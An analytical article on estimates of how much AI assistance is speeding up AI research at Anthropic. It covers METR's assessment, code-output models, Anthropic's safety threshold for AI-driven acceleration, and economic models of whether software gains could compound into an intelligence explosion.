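Kwa therefore also tried models with different elasticities of substitution, which measure how easily code can replace other work. The elasticity is 0 if code and other work are needed in fixed proportions, 1 in the simple model above, and higher if code can replace other work more easily.

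| Elasticity | Coding speed-up needed to explain the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes whether other work is a serious bottleneck or code is a good substitute for it. If other work is a bottleneck, researchers will move their time away from coding, so eight times the code implies an enormous coding speed-up, which frees a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all day coding, and a small speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold increase. The two effects almost cancel at this size, but that is a coincidence and wouldn't hold as well for a much larger increase.

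The estimate is more sensitive to the share of the job that was coding. Kwa chose 50% because it was about the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. A share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9, and 70% would give 4.3.

Kwa worries more that the new code may not be equivalent to the old. In the 2025 trial, ten developers who worked both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use it. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as wordy, a central estimate that Kwa calls sketchy, then useful code has risen to only 4.4 times the old level and the uplift is about 2.1. But he doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and output then rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and later to 8 times.

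Researchers may also write code that barely helps. Kwa's colleagues have built a tool that draws all the dependencies between tasks in a project, and have redone a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Nobody would have bothered to do either by hand. People may write more code because it has become more fun, whereas in the model they divide their time in whatever way is best for research.

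AI could speed up routine code much more than the code that matters most. When Kwa allows for this, his estimates fall to between 2.3 and 2.7. Other errors would make the simple estimate too low. For example, if AI made non-coding work 1.3 times as productive, it would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. His overall guess is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and only Claude has checked the mathematics.

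A researcher who gets 2.8 times as much done doesn't make research go 2.8 times faster, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

speed of research = (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

With the same chips, 2.83 times the labour gives about 1.8 times the speed (2.83^0.55). Doubling the speed would take about 3.5 times the labour. This could reconcile Kwa's result with Anthropic's April 2026 statement that Claude Mythos Preview was "well short of" doubling the company's pace. Kwa and Anthropic were probably estimating different things.

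### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best direct evidence on the pace of AI progress comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks from mid-August. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, mostly for data analysis.

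According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic also supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR dated these models from the day they became available to most employees. It didn't ask to use the models itself, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information.

The public part of the analysis relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

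Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump with Mythos and otherwise the same rate of improvement as before. Including the unreleased internal models makes a lasting change of pace look more likely.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A larger problem is that such an index has no natural unit. Suppose one model solves 80% of a benchmark and the next solves 90%. The size of that step depends on how hard the remaining problems are, so building the index requires an assumption about their difficulty. METR found that other reasonable assumptions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later pace look faster than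 it is.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The lower estimate is a good reason not to treat 1.9 as settled, though it does not necessarily show how much AI has sped up the whole industry.

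METR also drew on evidence it couldn't publish in reaching its overall judgement. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR is uncertain how these tasks relate to broader, messier work.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

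A faster pace could have causes other than AI help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't one of them. It thinks non-AI factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause.

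Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that the speed-up due to AI is 1.7 times. We get the same number by adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original pace. They note that this is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, which many people considered extreme when it appeared. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year, according to Mowshowitz.

New training methods can also speed up AI progress without AI doing any research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. But the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so METR's comparison period already includes them. They can't by themselves explain a further acceleration after October 2025, though a later training method could have had a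 similar effect.

METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence behind the 80% figure that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR could disclose when a redaction affected its findings, and it adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

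METR has some reasons to be cautious about offending Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. Anthropic also offered one team member a job during the work. That person declined, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their contributions. Halfway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Outsiders have to take the estimate largely on trust, though none of this suggests that it is wrong.

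Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, emphasises that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the more important findings, but it is also among the hardest to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

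### Anthropic's threshold

A factor of two matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's (2026) summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. The doubling must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from more compute or other inputs.

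Since early 2026, METR has been reviewing Anthropic's public claims about the risks of automated AI research, and has twice agreed with the conclusion while criticising the case for it. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through such research. METR accepted this but found the evidence inadequate. The supporting staff survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no" in its summary. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the case relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not made public.

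Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, Brinsa reports. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public report would have been more informative if it had said "about two" instead of "less than two".

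METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. The review also found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it said it had done so. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company had already crossed the threshold.

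Part of the difference comes from the wording. If AI has to account for the whole doubling, a speed-up of 1.7 times falls a little short. If the total pace has to double and AI only has to be the main cause, 1.9 times is too close to 2 to tell whether it has. An estimate with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the company is above or below 2, so a rule that allows for expected progress is more usable than one that requires a clear measurement.

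### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Cotra uses METR's estimate to work out how much faster researchers must be working. Models improve partly through larger training runs and partly through better software, meaning better algorithms and training methods. AI help speeds up only the software improvements. If software used to provide two-thirds of progress and larger runs one-third, doubling the total requires software progress to rise from 2/3 to 5/3, which is 2.5 times as fast.

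Software progress itself depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the company has no extra chips, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, as in the simple version of Kwa's model. The required uplift therefore depends heavily on which estimate of the pace we use:

| Overall pace due to AI | Software progress | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.60 times | 2.6 times |
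| 1.7 times | 2.05 times | 4.2 times |
| 2.0 times | 2.50 times | 6.3 times |

Cotra's own estimate is that doubling the pace of progress takes an uplift of 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. An uplift of 10 means that each researcher gets through ten days of thinking, reading and typing in a day. This is different from giving each researcher ten colleagues, because ten people get in one another's way.

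She notes that this is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff reported in October. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. The agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because the lowest row within METR's range would require an uplift close to Kwa's second-quarter estimate, well below what the staff reported.

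Kwa's simple formula would convert the third-quarter code count, more than 45 times the 2024 level, into an uplift of 6.7. Greenblatt's formula would then imply that research is about 2.8 times faster, which is near the top of METR's range. The two code figures may not be comparable, and the additional code is probably worth less per line, as Kwa feared. These methods all indicate that the gain is real and probably large, but their estimates of its size differ by a factor of about four.

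### When gains compound

A doubled pace could be the start of a runaway process or a single step up. Economists study the difference with an equation for how research effort improves software:

growth rate of S = c × E^a / S^b.

S is the level of the software, measured by how much it achieves per unit of computation. E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent a is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

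If only people do the research, E grows as fast as the company can hire. If AI does all of it, software that is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(a − b). Each doubling of S takes less time than the last if a is greater than b, and more time if a is smaller.

If a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before (2^(−0.1) = 0.93). If b is 0.75 instead, each takes 11% more (2^(0.15) = 1.11). The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

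| Doubling | Length if b = 0.5 | Length if b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 5.6 months | 6.7 months |
| Fifth | 4.5 months | 9.1 months |
| Tenth | 3.2 months | 15.3 months |
| All ten together | 45 months | 100 months |

At a constant pace, ten doublings would take 60 months. In the first case, progress eventually becomes explosive, but ten doublings still take almost four years. In the second case, software still becomes about 1,000 times better, but more slowly. Whether a exceeds b therefore determines the long-run outcome, while progress over the next year or two depends more on its current pace.

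Researchers usually report the ratio a/b, which is 1.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated this ratio for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). The best data came from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers keep detailed records of their tests. Its estimated ratio was about 0.8. Estimates for other kinds of software were mostly higher, but much less certain.

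Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed evidence of this kind in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that the feedback could plausibly outweigh diminishing returns even if the supply of chips stopped growing. In a later model, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which covers everything from gains that fade quickly to a very abrupt explosion. A chess program may also be a poor guide to language models, and the past data come from human researchers, whose numbers changed slowly.

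The newest arguments rely less on these ratios and more on the acceleration at Anthropic. Cotra argues that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. But the public data contain only one clear change of pace, when a straight trend line became steeper in late 2025, and we can't tell from one change whether the trend will steepen again.

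### Whether labour can replace compute

The equation treats research effort as a single quantity, but an AI company's effort combines labour with computing power, and better software directly increases only the labour. If Greenblatt's exponents are right and the number of chips stays fixed, effort would grow only as S^0.55, because researchers would have to wait for experiments. The effective value of a would then fall from 0.6 to 0.33. With b = 0.5, each doubling would take about 12% more time than the one before, instead of 7% less, so growth would slow down rather than become explosive.

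This calculation may be too pessimistic. With better software, an experiment needs less compute to reach the same level of performance. More labour can also save compute, by catching bugs before a run starts or by testing an idea on a tiny network first. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 medium-sized experiments a month, and its agents raise the number of proposals from 100 to 1,000. The company gains a lot if the agents can tell which 100 are most promising, and almost nothing if they can't. Research judgement therefore partly determines how well labour can replace compute.

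In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, the same kind of measure that Kwa used for code and other work. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all the compute available for research, the elasticity was about 2.6, which means that labour can replace compute quite easily.

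They then allowed for the growing size of the best models. If a company has ten times the chips but an experiment on a frontier model needs ten times as much computation, it can't run any more of those experiments than before. Measured this way, the elasticity was close to zero, which means labour can hardly replace compute. Which version is right depends on whether lessons from small experiments carry over to large models, and data from only four companies isn't enough to settle it.

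In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and public estimates of these figures have typically been too high. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

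These statements are compatible because researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, which together can use far more computation than the final training run. If software provides nearly all of the progress, then in Cotra's calculation software has to improve only about twice as fast to double the overall pace. The uplift needed for that falls from 6.3 to about 4, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

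The supply of chips is growing too, and Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year. Greenblatt's formula implies that this alone makes research about 1.6 times faster each year, if ideas don't get harder to find. Anthropic's threshold excludes the contribution from compute, so progress could speed up a great deal without meeting the threshold.

Growing compute can also sustain a faster pace without an explosion. The fading case, with a = 0.6, b = 0.5 and Greenblatt's exponents, is an example if compute triples every year. If only people do the research and their number grows by half each year, the pace settles at about 1.2 doublings of software a year. If AI does all the research, the new chips also run more AI researchers, and the pace eventually settles at about 5.6 doublings a year. That is more than four times as fast, but it stays level for as long as compute keeps tripling.
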